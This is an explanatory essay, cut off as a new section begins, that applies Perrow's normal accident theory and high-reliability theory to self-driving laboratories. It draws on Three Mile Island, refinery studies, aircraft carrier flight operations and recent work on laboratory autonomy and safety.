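# Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory applied to self-driving laboratories

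## What a self-driving laboratory is and how it can fail

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on the results of earlier ones, and automated equipment performs it. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to look for catalysts, battery materials, drugs and proteins, and some run for days with little human help. The equipment uses furnaces and handles solvents, fine powders and sometimes live cells, so a mistake can injure someone or start a fire. The mistake may well happen when nobody is in the room.

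Two social science theories try to explain why some hazardous systems have serious accidents while others rarely do. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, attributes accidents to the structure of the system. High-reliability theory focuses on how people organize the work. Both are usually applied to places like nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, so a laboratory where software chooses the chemistry is a new kind of case for them.

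### One experiment round the loop

In 2020 chemists at the University of Liverpool set a mobile robot to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot moved around an ordinary laboratory and carried out 688 experiments in eight days (Tobias and Wahab, *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, 2025). People chose the goal and the ingredients. Everything after that ran in a loop, and following one vial shows its parts.

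The planner is the algorithm or AI model that decides which experiment to run. Liverpool's was a Bayesian search with no chemical theory in it. A planner of this type fits a statistical model to every result so far, and for each untried recipe *x* the model supplies a predicted yield μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). A common rule is then to run the recipe with the largest value of

μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

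where κ is a number the researchers choose. With a small κ the search stays near recipes that have already worked, and with a large one it moves into regions where the model has little data. In some newer laboratories the planner is a large language model, which proposes the next experiment in text or code.

The chosen recipe goes to the orchestrator, the software that schedules instruments and robots and sends them commands. It breaks the recipe into steps, such as dispensing the powder, adding the liquid, capping the vial and carrying it to the next station. When mobile robots carry the vials, one central program usually coordinates all the equipment (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, *PREVENT*, 2025), and the robots charge and recalibrate between jobs. An instrument then measures the hydrogen, and the reading returns to the planner, which refits its model. This changes μ and σ for this recipe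 and similar ones, and the planner uses the new values to choose the next recipe.

Sensors also have to show whether each step has physically worked, but this feedback is much more limited. Mobile robots mostly run open-loop, meaning they carry out a command without checking its effect. Laser scanners keep them from hitting things and force sensors register unexpected obstacles, but according to Veeramani and colleagues, a robot can drop a vial and carry on. In *Rise of the Robochemist*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) add that robots have trouble detecting when a liquid starts to boil or a gas condenses, which a chemist at the bench would see at once.

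### The difference from ordinary automation

In *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues distinguish self-driving laboratories from ordinary automation by how the system picks experiments, adapts its methods and joins several tools into one workflow. Automatic titrators and clinical analysers went on sale in the 1950s, and drug companies began running large parallel screens with robots in the 1990s, but people decided in advance which experiments those machines would perform. A cloud laboratory, which rents out equipment over the internet, is also ordinary automation if the customer has fixed every run beforehand.

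A self-driving laboratory does not strictly need modern AI. According to Tobias and Wahab, the first published one that optimized a chemical reaction dates to 1988. A robotic arm carried samples to a spectrophotometer, and a program changed the reaction time or the amount of one reagent to raise the yield.

A safety officer can review a fixed list of experiments before the first one starts. In a self-driving laboratory, the planner chooses experiments as results come in, so people can approve only limits in advance, such as which chemicals and temperatures are allowed and how many runs. Tobias and Wahab recommend that the responsible people review and approve all experimental plans and executable code. That is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow when the planner produces new plans within hours of getting results.

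### How much people still do

Researchers usually grade these laboratories on a five-level scale adapted from self-driving cars. In Tobias and Wahab's version, a level 1 machine helps with single tasks, and level 2 automates some of the thinking, such as writing a protocol. At level 3, the minimum for a self-driving laboratory, the system runs repeated cycles by itself and needs people only when something abnormal happens. A level 4 system also revises the hypotheses that people gave it, and at level 5 people supply only a high-level goal. In mid-2025, Tobias and Wahab put most existing laboratories at level 3, some at level 4 and none at level 5.

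Sources can assign different autonomy levels to the same laboratory. Tobias and Wahab put the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic powders in furnaces, at level 4, as do Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026). *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at level 5, on the ground that its loop runs entirely independently of human supervision. That is hard to accept, because Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a jammed rack at night can halt the work until a graduate student logs in from bed.

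One problem with a single autonomy level is that it combines software and hardware. Tobias and Wahab also describe a second scale that scores them separately. The software score depends on who sets the range of possible experiments and who picks among them, and the hardware score depends on how much of the physical work runs unattended. A high autonomy level does not indicate how safe a laboratory is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting autonomy separately from reliability, meaning how often and how badly a system errs, and from the potential consequences of failure.

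In 2026, the division of labour between scientists and AI varies considerably. At Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, scientists have normally designed the experiments and used AI to translate the designs into robot instructions. According to Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026), an OpenAI model also designed the experiments in a recent collaboration, though people still set the questions and constraints.

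*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal kind of shared control. An AI agent worked on a plate of 28 small reactions, using an instrument that separates and identifies the chemicals in a sample. A researcher approved the objective, the method, the permitted samples and the number of injections once. The agent then chose what to measure next and interpreted the results, and the researcher could stop it at any time. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

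Software checks screened the agent's requests to the instrument and refused 12 in the first 52 minutes. An ordinary change of plan created a gap in these safeguards. About twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step.

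Large shared facilities have more reason for caution. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* calls full autonomy an "unacceptable operational risk" at national facilities that many research groups use, because a failure there costs so much and the groups' experiments vary so widely.

Even a highly autonomous laboratory involves a fair number of people. Canty and colleagues distinguish the developers who build it, the technicians who repair and restock it, and the users who choose hypotheses and oversee the learning, often remotely. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Chemist Eye* (2026) that some of these people come from engineering or computer science and may lack a chemist's background in chemical safety.

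### What can go wrong

Many faults in self-driving laboratories start small. Wu and colleagues, who study how a person can rescue a stalled robot by remote control, simulated three such faults: a transfer that halts halfway, a run that cannot start because a vial holder is missing, and a gripper that drops a glass vial. They argue that current systems are designed as if automation were nearly perfect, with robot arms programmed for objects in exact positions, so small departures from the plan can interrupt the workflow and sometimes cause further failures.

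Some hazards arise even when no part is broken. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a plate sealer whose metal surfaces stay hot after use. Even if the program is correct, the handover to the next device or to a person can be unsafe unless the software checks the temperature or enforces a wait.

Faults also pass in both directions between the software and the physical laboratory. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes planning errors that end in physical harm, and sensor failures that give the software wrong information about the state of the laboratory. Language-model planners are a particular worry because they can write a protocol that is valid code but specifies dangerous chemistry.

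A failure can cause injury, a fire or toxic release, damaged equipment, or corrupted results that steer later experiments. Injuries, fires and toxic releases can happen in any laboratory, but mobile robots add to the risk. They can collide with people and spill what they carry, and their lithium batteries are flammable. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues note that current fire detection systems have no control over the robots, so a robot might keep working during a fire until somebody shuts it down by hand. It might also drive into the flames on its way to a parking spot that is meant to be safe.

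Tobias and Wahab observe that self-driving laboratories typically handle small amounts of reagent, which limits the scale of most incidents. Biological work is the exception, because an escaped pathogen can multiply. Equipment damage mostly causes expense and delay, though a broken instrument may also leak or overheat.

Corrupted results are the harm most specific to this kind of laboratory, and probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose a badly capped vial loses its hydrogen before the measurement. The reading comes back near zero, and the planner lowers μ for that recipe and its neighbours. It also lowers σ there, because the region has now been sampled. Both changes make the planner less likely to test the region again, so a good catalyst may stay undiscovered without any alarm sounding. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) makes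 the general point that one false observation can distort later decisions.

Something similar happened in the 28-reaction campaign, where two samples gave no usable data. The agent flagged both as possible failed sample transfers, and organic chemists agreed. A simpler program might have recorded that neither reaction made any product.

A false result can also lead to a physical hazard. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that a planner that relies on its model where the model is poor may waste hours of robot time or trigger hazardous conditions. Results can be misinterpreted even when every machine works properly. The A-Lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials. According to Scientific American, a correction followed after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

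Tobias and Wahab distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns intended harm. Both accident theories are about safety, so sabotage, hacking and weapons work are a separate problem.

### The state of safety in the field

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article, compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies. It argues that safety must become a leading research priority as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes. It covers accidents ranging from near-misses to catastrophic failures.

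Tobias and Wahab would like planners to import the relevant safety information for each experiment and act on it. They find that the literature has not focused on this, though they note that scientific papers seldom discuss laboratory safety at all. In early 2026, *Safe-SDL* still described systematic work on safety boundaries and control mechanisms as limited.

Individual safeguards (devices, rules or software checks added to prevent or limit harm) do exist. Chemist Eye, the Liverpool system of cameras and a vision-language model, scored 88% at spotting possible hazards when its developers tested it on recorded laboratory data. False alarms are also a problem. Veeramani and colleagues point out that when a detector stops the work for no reason, someone has to come back to restart it, which defeats the purpose of running unattended.

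A good public record of failures would help more than another detector. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that studies report error rates for each step, how the system failed and whether it recovered. It also calls for formal safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe to operate, wherever robots run unattended or share space with people. Without such data, a low number of published accidents is weak evidence that the laboratories are safe.

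Researchers disagree somewhat about whether autonomy makes a laboratory safer or more dangerous. Tobias and Wahab treat supervising an autonomous machine as a minor extension of traditional laboratory safety, and they think autonomy could improve safety because people get tired and stop paying attention. *Safe-SDL* points out that traditional safety rules assume a trained person is present to recognize the signs of a runaway reaction and step in. Both points seem right, because taking the chemist out of the room protects them from an accident but also removes the person most likely to notice one developing.

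Little published work applies either accident theory directly to self-driving laboratories, so the theories' predictions remain largely untested there. Normal accident theory predicts that a system's structure will eventually cause serious accidents if its parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and leave too little time to intervene. High-reliability theory holds that people can keep such accidents rare through the way they organize, learn from small failures and share authority. A third view, from systems-safety engineering, is that engineers can prevent accidents by identifying dangerous interactions beforehand and designing the system so that those interactions cannot occur.

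## Normal accident theory: why some systems are said to make accidents inevitable

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory from one case, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He wrote a paper for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, but he disagreed with its report, which mostly blamed the plant's operators. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow argued that the operators had followed their training and that the fault lay in the plant's design, which would eventually have led to an accident under any crew. His 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*, extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, dams and other technologies.

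### Three Mile Island

A reactor of this type has two loops of water. The primary loop carries high-pressure water through the core, where it picks up heat. That heat passes to a secondary loop, where water boils into steam that drives a turbine. Piccard's *Book Review Normal Accidents* (2011), a detailed summary of the book, describes the accident.

The accident began when the pumps in the secondary loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a purification unit and caused a false signal. Two emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves that maintenance workers had shut two days earlier and nobody had reopened. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators, and they took eight minutes to discover that the valves were closed.

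The primary loop could no longer shed its heat, so its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some water out, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because the light only registered that the control system had sent the command to close. The plant had added this light after an earlier failure of the same valve. All four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the relief valve and the misleading light) came within thirteen seconds.

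The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of coolant. Other pumps began injecting fresh water, which would have kept the core covered. But no instrument measured the water level in the core, so the operators relied on the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb pressure shocks. It seemed to be filling with water. They had been trained to prevent this, because a full tank can't absorb shocks, so they cut the injection back. More than half the core melted. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

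Perrow argues that the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures alone. All but the one involving the new indicator light had happened before. Relief valves of this kind had failed at least eleven times at other plants, and one operator recalled about five valves being in the wrong position during this reactor's short life. Together, though, the failures produced readings that made no sense, with pressure low in the core and high in the pressurizer. So many alarms went off that the operators had to silence some, and at one point the computer printout ran an hour and a half behind. Perrow writes that "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand" when failures combine in this way, and he calls the effect negative synergy.

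A better rule might not have helped the operators either. After the accident, experts told plants of this design to keep injecting water. A few months later, another plant followed the new instructions and they proved dangerous, so the experts reversed most of the change. In Perrow's view, the difficulty is that operators have to choose a response before they can know which kind of emergency they are in.

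### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident, both of which start with a part failing. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence that designers anticipated. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that designers did not anticipate and that trained operators cannot understand at the time. Perrow reserves the word "accident" for events that damage or disrupt at least a whole subsystem. He calls a smaller event, such as a broken valve that affects nothing else, an incident.

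Perrow himself estimated that system accidents are a small minority. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety. He estimated that 90% of these events were incidents and 10% were accidents, and that perhaps 5% to 10% of the accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1% of the reported events.

A pure system accident can happen even when nobody has done anything seriously wrong, and most famous disasters were not of this kind. Perrow's encyclopedia entry judges that the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers all made large and avoidable mistakes. He says such accidents persist because of pressure to produce, because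 investigators find it convenient to blame operators, and because companies can leave the public to bear the cost.

### The signs of complexity and coupling

Two properties together make a system prone to these accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means there is so little slack between steps that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. In his 1984 book, Perrow wrote that the two properties "inevitably will produce an accident". *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary with an aviation example, objects that he can't quite mean this, since the properties don't produce an accident unless some part fails. The theory is easier to defend as the claim that small failures are certain to occur in any large system, and that in a complex and tightly coupled one some of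 them will eventually combine.

Perrow lists eight signs of interactive complexity and six of tight coupling.

| Property | Sign | Example from industry |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive complexity | Parts sit close together | One explosion disables two neighbouring systems that have no other link |
| Interactive complexity | Common-mode connections (one part serves several functions) | A heat exchanger fails and upsets both the process it cools and the process it heats |
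| Interactive complexity | Interconnected subsystems | At Three Mile Island, radioactive waste water ran into a different tank from the one operators expected, and the tank overflowed |
| Interactive complexity | Few substitutes for people or materials | Workers in very specialized jobs cannot fill in for one another |
| Interactive complexity | Feedback loops | A chemical plant warms an early step with waste heat from a later one, so trouble downstream returns upstream |
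| Interactive complexity | Many controls that affect one another | Cutting water injection protects the pressurizer but starves the reactor core |
| Interactive complexity | Indirect information | Operators infer the water level in a reactor core from pressure readings elsewhere |
| Interactive complexity | Limited understanding of the process | Engineers develop a chemical process by trial, and it works before anyone fully knows why |
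| Tight coupling | No room for delay | The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes |
| Tight coupling | Fixed order of steps | A continuous refinery process cannot run a later step first |
| Tight coupling | Only one way to reach the goal | A hydroelectric dam has few alternative ways to operate, while a carmaker can buy in a part it cannot make |
| Tight coupling | Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | A plant has no storage for half-finished material, so one stoppage halts everything |
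| Tight coupling | Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | A reactor needs purpose-built emergency pumps, because nothing else on site can do their job |
| Tight coupling | Substitutes exist only where designers planned them | An airliner carries a co-pilot because nobody else aboard can replace the pilot |

A system with thousands of parts still counts as linear if its parts affect one another only in the expected production sequence or in ways that people can see. Even in complex systems, most interactions are linear. Piccard estimates that perhaps 90% of interactions are linear in a system prone to system accidents, and 99% in a safer one.

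Companies accept complexity and tight coupling because they are profitable. For example, reusing waste heat saves fuel. The steam generators at Three Mile Island boiled dry much faster than those in rival designs, which took 15 or 30 minutes, so operators had far less time to respond. But the design also let the reactor keep running when the turbine shut down, which avoided expensive stoppages.

Safeguards can add to the problem, since each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. In 1966 the Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The piece was an extra safety feature, and it didn't appear on the blueprints. Perrow classes this as a component failure accident, but it helps explain why he doubts that more safeguards always make a plant safer.

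### The two-by-two chart

Complexity and coupling vary independently, so Perrow plots systems on a chart with one property on each axis.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, "DNA" |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, research and development firms, government agencies with several goals |

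A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failure once the wall gives way, but the failure itself is easy to understand. A university's parts interact in many unplanned ways, some of which people there value, but a missing teacher or a bad decision rarely does much harm before someone replaces the teacher or reverses the decision. System accidents belong to the top right cell, where surprises spread too fast for anyone to correct them.

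"DNA" on the chart stands for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different sources. Perrow puts this laboratory work beside nuclear plants, but he puts research firms in general beside universities. A self-driving laboratory is hard to place by analogy because it is a research organization that also runs automated chemical or biological processes.

Perrow placed systems on the chart by his own judgement, and their positions can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled when new rules and narrower routes kept aircraft further apart. The jet engine has simpler interactions than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow thinks almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become less so, and he allows that nuclear plants may do the same in time.

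### Central command or local judgement

Perrow also argues that no organization is well suited to running a system in the top right cell, because such a system needs both central command and local judgement. Central command is needed because tight coupling makes events move fast and in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole plant, so everyone else must carry out their orders promptly. But complexity means that small failures can combine in odd ways, and the operators closest to the equipment are the ones who can work out what a combination means, so they need to use their own judgement.

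Piccard summarizes the conflict in terms of procedures. Operators should not take actions whose consequences nobody has analysed, so engineers write standard procedures and expect operators to follow them. But no procedure exists for a situation the engineers never imagined, and operators then have to think for themselves. The operators at Three Mile Island were acting as they had been trained to when they cut back the water. A crew that felt free to ignore its training might have saved the core that day, but the same freedom might have led it to wreck the pipes on another day.

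Perrow found that risky organizations usually favoured central control, which managers tend to prefer, and neglected the advantages of local judgement. He conceded that quick, central responses had real benefits. He could see no solution except to redesign the technology on a large scale and accept the loss of efficiency. High-reliability theorists disagree, and much of their work concerns organizations that seem to combine central control with local judgement.

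### Why "normal" accidents can be rare

Perrow uses "normal" to mean inherent in the system. He compares such accidents to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He was less consistent about how often to expect them. In 1981 he called them "infrequent, but far from rare", and predicted about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. The later encyclopedia entry calls them rare. A few years without such accidents would therefore count against the earlier version of the theory, but hardly at all against the later one.

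Catastrophes are rarer still because, Perrow argues, many conditions have to coincide. The Bhopal disaster required a large volume of toxic gas and a population living nearby in houses that let the gas in, with no warning and a poor emergency response. Between 4,000 and 10,000 people died. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but each time some other condition was missing. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were on site and most of the townspeople were out shopping.

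A long record without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a system cannot cause one. About eight months after the Bhopal disaster, gas escaped from another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, which safety inspectors had recently declared very safe. About 100 people needed hospital treatment.

Perrow revised his view of where the theory applies. At the start of 2000, many computers failed because they could not handle the new date, but the failures stayed separate. He found this reassuring and concluded that the theory fits single systems with fixed connections, such as one plant or one aircraft, better than the looser links between such systems.

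### What Perrow would abandon or redesign

Perrow's recommendations for a system depend on its catastrophic potential and how hard it would be to do without, neither of which appears on his chart of complexity and coupling. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because their catastrophic potential is high and, in his view, they would not be hard to do without. He would restrict DNA research and some marine transport, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. Chemical plants share a cell with nuclear plants on the chart, but he treats them more leniently because he judges their potential harm and the alternatives to them differently.

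For the systems that society keeps, Perrow recommends making them smaller, moving them away from people and loosening the links between their parts. One of his examples is the pool of used fuel on top of some nuclear reactors, which a power failure could turn into a second hazard. He sees no engineering reason to put it there. He would also make operators pay for the risks they create, for instance by requiring every propane truck in a city to carry enough insurance to replace a few office buildings.

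These recommendations are less fatalistic than the theory's reputation suggests. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), the systems-safety engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson credit Perrow with identifying the two properties but think he gives up too easily on designing them out.

### Hopkins's objections

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, is one of the theory's most persistent critics. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he argues that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are too vague to tell which ones, and that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects. He also finds it of little use for policy.

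Perrow would accept that normal accidents are a small minority, since he says himself that component failures cause the vast majority of accidents. His best defence is that a small class can still be important if better management cannot eliminate it, especially in a plant that could kill thousands. But he judged Bhopal and Chernobyl to be avoidable mistakes, which weakens this defence a good deal. If the worst industrial disasters of the period were all avoidable, normal accident theory is a claim about one unusual kind of accident and not much of a guide to disasters in general.

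The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Perrow gives no rule for how many signs a system must show or how much weight each one carries. *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2003) quotes an early reviewer who complained that this made Perrow's examples seem "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective".

It is also unclear whose expectations count when an interaction is "unanticipated". Sammarco imagines a worker who switches a machine to manual to clear a jam and then back to automatic. The machine resumes its earlier automatic cycle and injures the worker. The worker would call this a system accident because the movement was unexpected, while the designer would call it operator error because the machine worked as designed. The same disagreement could easily arise in a laboratory where chemists use robots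 that someone else programmed.

Three Mile Island has this problem too, because some people had anticipated it. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the water. The reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, so the core survived. An engineer from the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, investigated and wrote a memo proposing a warning to every plant with this equipment. The memo circulated for months. Eventually someone asked the manager responsible about it at a water cooler, but the answer was too vague to show which danger the manager meant. The warning went out after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after the first memo. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had separately described much the same sequence of events in a report that reached the nuclear regulator in 1977 and the manufacturer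 in 1978.

Hopkins (2001) concludes in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that the accident was not normal in Perrow's sense. He attributes it to management failure, following a tradition that pays particular attention to how organizations communicate information. He suspects that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and notes that a theory of management failure does this equally well.

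Perrow had told the story of the memos himself in 1981. He thought everyone involved had given the warning a priority that seemed reasonable at the time. The regulator was receiving some 2,000 event reports a year, and the one that mattered stands out only in hindsight. Even a crew that had read the warning would have needed to remember it years later and recognize that it applied. He also noticed that loose connections between organizations weaken warnings, so news of a disturbance that spreads through one plant in seconds can take years to reach a neighboring plant.

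This reply is fair about warnings in general but less convincing about Davis-Besse, which was an actual accident with the same valve and the same mistaken response, and which the manufacturer's engineer had understood. Hopkins seems to have the better case on whether Three Mile Island was preventable, though Perrow is more persuasive on why the operators could not understand the accident once it had started.

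Hopkins's study of the accident at the Longford gas plant in Australia supports the same conclusion. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) discusses the study's account of hazard and operability analysis, in which engineers systematically imagine everything that might go wrong in a plant and plan for it. The investigation found that these analyses had covered only some of the risks at Longford. An interaction may seem unforeseeable in the control room only because nobody did the analysis that would have revealed it.

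Hopkins also criticizes later versions of the theory, which add group interests and the limits of human reasoning. The political scientist Scott Sagan included these in his study of American nuclear weapons, and Perrow welcomed the result as another reason why accidents are inevitable. Hopkins replies that such additions replace the theory. He has a point, because complexity and coupling don't explain an accident caused by rivalry between departments.

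### Measuring the theory

If vagueness is the main weakness, measurement is the obvious remedy. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried it on software. He drew a program's requirements as a network of points joined by arrows and calculated 15 measures of how tangled the network was. One of them counts the independent paths through it:

V = *e* − *n* + 2

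where *e* is the number of arrows and *n* the number of points. Four points in a simple chain have three arrows, so V is 1. With seven arrows between the same four points, V is 5.

He then asked 32 people to operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system. Five of the 15 measures correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found the system, and all three qualities declined as complexity rose. This supports Perrow's claim that complexity makes systems harder to understand. The experiment did not involve accidents, so it can't show that complexity causes them.

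Frederick Wolf tested the theory against real accidents in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). He writes that researchers had rarely tested it since 1984, and he describes his own test as robust. Sammarco (2003) explains the method using Wolf's 2000 doctoral dissertation, which covered 36 refineries from 1992 to 1997.

Wolf treated each refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. The joints, or nodes, are where staff monitor and control things like flow, pressure and temperature. His complexity index is the largest number of different states that the whole refinery could be in:

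C = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of measurement *k* at node *j* of process *i*, and ∏ means that these numbers are multiplied together. A small plant with two nodes, each with three measurements that can be low, normal or high, has 3⁶ = 729 possible states. A third such node raises the number to 3⁹ = 19,683, so a growing plant quickly has too many combinations for anyone to check them all.

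Wolf measured coupling by the type of manufacturing process. He rated continuous processes as tightly coupled, since they run in a fixed order with little slack, and batch or semi-continuous processes as more loosely coupled. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions, than the other refineries.

Comparing refineries that have many accidents with refineries that have few gives better evidence than a collection of accident stories. Perrow himself complains that investigators who find two conditions present at an accident never check the plants that had both and ran safely. The refinery comparison partly makes that check.

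Wolf's result still falls short of confirming the theory. Sammarco objects that the index applies only to refineries and gives a whole plant a single, coarse rating for coupling. The index also rises with the number of processes and nodes, and a larger refinery has more equipment that can leak, so size might explain some of the difference. More fundamentally, Wolf counted releases, fires and explosions of every sort, whereas Perrow's claim is about system accidents. The result suggests that complex, tightly coupled plants are more dangerous on average, but it doesn't show that their accidents were unforeseeable or that good management could not have prevented them.

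In a follow-up study, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found that a refinery's resources were related to its record of accidental releases. If there were no real relationship, a result like this would have about a 1% probability of arising by chance. He suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. Despite the paper's title, this also partly supports Hopkins, because if a manager can tighten a system's coupling by cutting its budget, then part of what Perrow attributes to structure is a choice that managers can reverse.

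## High-reliability theory: how some hazardous organizations keep accidents rare

High-reliability theory began with the study of organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organizations that did dangerous, complicated work under time pressure but had very few serious failures. Its members included the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Paula Consolini. They studied air traffic control, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, and the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

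The Berkeley group accepted that these systems were complex and tightly coupled, but thought people could do more to manage this than Perrow allowed. Accident researchers usually start from a failure and look for its causes. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) explains that the group instead started from nearly error-free work and looked for what kept it that way.

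### Flight operations on an aircraft carrier

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes operations observed aboard two aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. Aircraft take off and land on one short runway that moves with the sea, while crews refuel other aircraft with the engines running, close to live bombs. Many of the sailors are about twenty years old. Almost the entire crew changes about every forty months, and half the officers leave each year. No manual explains how to run the whole ship, and probably no one knows every task.

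The landing procedure shows how the crew catch mistakes. An incoming aircraft hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and machines below control how hard the cable pulls. Separate teams set four of these machines by hand for the aircraft's weight and speed. The cable can pull the hook out of the aircraft if the setting is too heavy, or let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck if it is too light. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in while operators repeat the settings. The constant talk sounds incoherent to an outsider, but experienced sailors are listening for anything that departs from the routine and react almost at once.

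In April 1987 the Enterprise took its 250,000th landing of this kind, bringing the total number of settings to about a million. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced sailors thought there had been six or seven serious setting errors across the US fleet in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimate the rate of such errors at about one in a million settings.

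This is an impressive record, but it doesn't show that the cross-checking produced it. The Navy did not document setting errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how many the listeners caught. Perhaps the teams simply set the machines carefully.

Better evidence comes from a crew that missed some of its usual preparation. Before a deployment, a crew practises at sea for many weeks, starting with single aircraft and building up to a full schedule. One carrier lost two weeks of practice to a cost-saving measure and had to finish its training during a difficult exercise. Rochlin and colleagues report that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is one case, and "visibly" is the observers' own judgement, but it suggests that the training helped reduce those risks.

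The Enterprise also ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues suspect that an unusually demanding exercise was partly to blame. The navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, and Roberts thought it would benefit from the flight deck's rules. One ship could evidently have a remarkable record in one department and a serious accident in another. Thirty years later, Roberts acknowledges in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the research group studied only parts of larger organizations and may have solved the wrong problem as a result.

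### How authority moves

The Berkeley group responded to Perrow's dilemma over central command and local judgement by arguing that an organization can switch between them. La Porte and Consolini described three patterns of authority in 1991. In routine work, people follow rank and standard procedures. When the tempo rises, the people with the relevant knowledge make the decisions, whatever their rank. In an emergency, people take up roles they have rehearsed.

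On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranked sailor can suspend flight operations without asking anyone, and in some circumstances must do so. Superiors may review the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. Planning is also less hierarchical than the formal chain of command. Officers from different units argue over the next day's flights, each protecting their own unit from unsafe demands, and they ask a senior officer to decide only when they can't agree.

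Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the project, explained in 1987 why so much local judgement need not cause chaos. If training gives everyone the same assumptions about the work, people who decide separately will tend to decide consistently. The organization exercises much of its central control through training, months before an event, so it needs to give fewer orders during the event.

This is a good answer to part of Perrow's dilemma. A right to stop work is easiest to use when stopping leads to a safe state, in which equipment and materials can be left without the hazard growing. A carrier can stop launching aircraft at little risk, though those already in the air will eventually run short of fuel. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such option. Moving a decision to the person with the relevant knowledge also works only if somebody has that knowledge, and nobody in the control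 room there knew whether to add water or hold it back.

### What the organizations had in common

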